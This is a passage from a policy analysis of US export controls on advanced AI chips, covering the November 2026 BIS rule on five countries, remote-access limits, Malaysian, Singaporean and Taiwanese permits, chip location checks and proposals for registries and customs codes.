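The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and should give officials a much better view of these routes. It requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement covers re-exports from other countries, such as a server flown from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur, and transfers within each of the five countries. A Malaysian reseller who sells a server to another Malaysian company may therefore need an American licence, even though the sale creates no customs record.

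Companies based in the United States, and foreign subsidiaries of American parents, can receive the chips without a licence if the supplier reports the transaction. Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the goods must file the report, according to Morrison Foerster. The reports are monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Their value will depend on how much detail BIS demands. Serial numbers and the address of each data centre would give inspectors a list to check, whereas a total for each customer would add little to the sales records Nvidia already keeps.

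Together, the licences and reports could make the public trade statistics more useful to officials:

Unexplained trade = E − R − L

E is the value of computers that Taiwan records as exports to Malaysia, R is the value in the monthly reports, and L is the value shipped under licence. Suppose E is $2.7 billion in one month, American companies account for $1.5 billion and licensed buyers for $800 million. The remaining $400 million would consist of laptops, ordinary servers and any AI servers shipped without a licence. That is still a lot of trade to investigate, but far less than $2.7 billion.

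Like customs data, this data would come from the companies themselves. A front company can give a false end user on a licence application as easily as on a customs form. The exemption also gives smugglers a reason to invent an American parent company. The defendants in the Florida case had allegedly already set up a fake property business in Tampa.

The rule's other main control covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American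 arms embargo.

The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate TPP, which means adding up the TPP of all the chips that serve such customers:

Aggregate TPP = n₁ × TPP₁ + n₂ × TPP₂ + …

Each n is the number of chips of one model. At about 16,000 per H100, the limit is 750 H100s, or roughly 94 servers worth $23 million. About 300 B200s would reach it, so ByteDance's planned 36,000 in Malaysia would be about 120 times the limit. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, which makes it harder for an operator to stay below it by splitting a large customer's chips between connected sites.

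A data centre that already served such customers above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A data centre that starts doing so later also needs one, even if the original shipment was lawful. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. But the same chips can recommend videos one week and train a language model the next. Import records can't show that change, so officials would need the data centre's usage records.

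### Why these five countries

The rule says that the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the rule doesn't set out the evidence for each country. BIS therefore doesn't seem to have published any trade data to support its choice.

Public evidence supports some of the choices better than others. Malaysia has the largest known gap in server trade with China, and its customs officers have seized servers there. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company, and about $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers reportedly went to a firm in Bangkok, Thailand. The case for Indonesia is weaker. Megaspeed imported hardware there and a Shanghai start-up rented chips in Jakarta, but neither is evidence that chips left the country illegally.

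Brazil's inclusion is the hardest to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for not explaining why the country is on the list, and suggests the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok has planned a data centre. If so, the concern is presumably about who will use the chips, which the separate control on data centres already covers. India is not among the five, although C4ADS traced diverted Nvidia chips through it and Shreya sent more than a thousand controlled servers from there to Russia.

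Officials may have confidential evidence that would make the list of countries look more sensible. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has the export filings, may not have chosen them. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

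Bureaucracy Times also asks how much new licences can achieve compared with better enforcement of the old controls. Sending an H100 to China through Malaysia was already illegal, and a smuggler who ignored that rule can ignore the new licence requirement too. But BIS can now examine a buyer before the servers leave Taiwan or the United States. Examining buyers properly in four South-East Asian countries and Brazil will take a lot of staff time.

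The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions and a lower status under American export controls. If officials used trade gaps to decide whom to punish, they would first need to rule out innocent causes.

### Permits in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

Malaysia based its July 2025 permit rule on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The clause covers goods that are not on the official list of strategic items, and the government used it while considering whether to add AI chips to that list.

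The permit applies when chips leave Malaysia, so honest applicants give officials a record of departures but not of arrivals. Smugglers are unlikely to apply. The rule may affect smuggling mainly by letting customs officers seize undeclared chips under Malaysian law, as they did twice in 2026, without having to enforce an American law.

The missing record of arrivals became a problem as soon as the November rule took effect. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia had asked Washington for a list of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). He told parliament that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new controls because they lacked proper records of the customers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers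 list* (2026).

A list taken from American export filings would leave out servers shipped directly from Taiwan before the new rule. Malaysian customs would have declarations for those servers if the importer cleared them formally, but officials would have to separate them from other goods under the same codes. The ministry knows of 117 approved data-centre projects, which it planned to notify of the American requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A list of those projects is a good starting point, but it wouldn't include a trading company that buys servers only to resell them.

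Malaysia's willingness to help may also have limits. In November, Johari said data-centre operators should comply with the American rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). But Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim later accepted the rule for American firms while rejecting limits on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). American firms can avoid the new licence requirement, so if Malaysia declined to enforce the rule against other investors, BIS would have to check most of the licensed buyers without Malaysia's help.

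Singapore requires permits for goods on its own list of strategic items, but ministers said in early 2025 that the country had no obligation to enforce other governments' unilateral export controls. That helps explain why prosecutors in the $390 million server case charged the defendants with defrauding their suppliers. After the November rule, two ministries said that Singapore does "not condone" companies using their links with the country to break foreign export controls. They were also talking with American officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

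Taiwan requires export permits for what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of foreign organisations that its companies need a permit to supply. Taiwan's customs declarations would identify only the first buyer, but they are probably the best unpublished source on that first shipment, because so many servers start there and the exporter has little reason to misdescribe a lawful sale to Malaysia.

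### Checking the chips instead of the documents

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways of verifying where chips are, who has them and how people use them. All should be possible within about a year. The table gives six of their ratings, with the main weakness of each method.

| Method | How it works | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Follow a random sample of chips on paper from maker to data centre | Low | Forged papers and hidden owners |
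| Customer checks | Look for links between a buyer and restricted companies | Medium | Work before the sale but don't monitor chips afterwards |
| Remote video | Inspect the data centre through live cameras | Medium | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| On-site inspection | Visit and compare serial numbers with the records | High | Expensive, and replicas can fool inspectors |
| Random return requests | Tell the owner to send in a particular chip within 24 to 48 hours | High | Swapped serial numbers |
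| Delay-based location check | Time the chip's reply to a computer at a known place | High | Works only when the chip is installed and online |

Documents score low because the people under suspicion often write them. An inspector can see whether a machine exists, but inspections deserve their "high" rating only if they are done competently. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly impersonated an assistant from a local law firm while inspectors looked at replicas. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check people's credentials on arrival against a list the company submitted in advance, and to confirm that the equipment runs. The most reliable test is to verify a working chip's identity using the cryptographic key built into it.

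A delay-based check uses the same key. A trusted computer sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the answer takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, t is the time for the message to go there and back, and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore receives the answer after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 kilometres away. It could be in Johor or Kuala Lumpur but not in Hong Kong. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres away, so an answer from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

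A slow answer proves much less, because ordinary internet traffic takes detours and an operator can add a delay on purpose. A system that estimates location from typical internet speeds is easier to fool, because an unusually fast private cable can make a chip seem closer than it is. Anyone who took control of the trusted computers could falsify the times.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the method would cost less than $1 million for developing the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the network, or the price of 10 to 50 servers. Researchers have made a basic version work on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

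Location checks work only after a chip is installed and can respond to messages, so they complement shipping records, which cover its journey until then. A chip that never comes online would arouse suspicion only if somebody expected it to be online.

Random return requests rely on simple probability. If a share q of a customer's chips is missing and BIS asks for n chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is:

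P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 37 per cent of the chips were missing, the share if all of Megaspeed's unexplained GPUs were gone, ten requests would have a 99 per cent chance of including a missing chip. If 1 per cent were missing, BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95 per cent chance. The burden on an honest owner would be small, since data centres already swap out faulty chips. But the flight from Hong Kong to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler might be able to bring a chip back in time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier, which would make it harder to hide where the chip came from.

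Checks on individual chips can also miss entire sites. Avellar and Grunewald recall that international nuclear inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, partly because they concentrated on inspecting facilities. An inspector who counts every chip in a company's known data centres would not find chips in a warehouse the company never mentioned. Trade records might show that the company imported more chips than those data centres hold.

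### Proposals for better records

Most of these methods work better if BIS knows where each chip should be. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Every owner would have to give notice when reselling a chip, even within the same country, so that the registry stays up to date. The November rule already requires a licence for many such sales in five countries, so a short notice elsewhere would be a smaller burden than a licence.

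The registry would be large but manageable. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world has AI computing power equivalent to about 22 million H100s, so the registry might need around ten million entries. Governments already register far more cars than that, but cars are easier to check because police can read their number plates on public roads. Chips sit in private buildings, and a smuggler can fail to report a sale. The registry would therefore need random checks as well, and BIS would need foreign governments' help to cover resales abroad.

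Cloud companies would also worry about confidentiality, because a competitor who saw the registry would know how many chips each company had, and an attacker would know where they were. BIS already keeps export filings confidential and could do the same with a registry, perhaps letting accredited auditors see the parts they need, though no system for accrediting them exists yet.

A separate customs code for AI accelerators and servers would help outsiders most. It would have settled much of the argument about Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, because nobody would have had to guess how many of the computers were AI servers. The 2028 edition of the Harmonized System does not appear to include such a code, and later editions take years to negotiate. The closest equivalents so far are the narrow tariff lines for imports that US customs created in January 2026.

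Countries can act sooner by adding their own digits to the six-digit Harmonized System codes. They could define the new codes by total processing performance (TPP), which exporters could look up for each chip model. But mirror statistics would improve only if trading partners adopted the same definition. A narrow code might also reveal a company's sales if it were the only exporter to a country, so statistical agencies would have to withhold some figures.

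The United States wouldn't need a new code for its own exports. Export filings already contain the ECCN, so officials could publish monthly totals for 4A090 by destination without naming any company. This would cost little, but the totals would cover only goods leaving the United States.

A more specific customs code makes honest records more precise. It may also make a false declaration easier to prosecute, since an exporter could no longer claim that an AI server was just another computer. But no code would prevent false descriptions like the one officials found at Kuala Lumpur's airport.

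Exchanging customs records would help more with false declarations, because officials could compare the export and import records for the same shipment. If Taiwan told Malaysia about every AI server it sent, Malaysian officials would have the list of importers they asked Washington for, and could ask those companies to show where the servers were. The countries could limit the exchange to a few product codes and keep company names confidential. Records of the final shipment into mainland China or Hong Kong would still be missing unless both shared their import data, and Beijing has little reason to help enforce controls directed against it.
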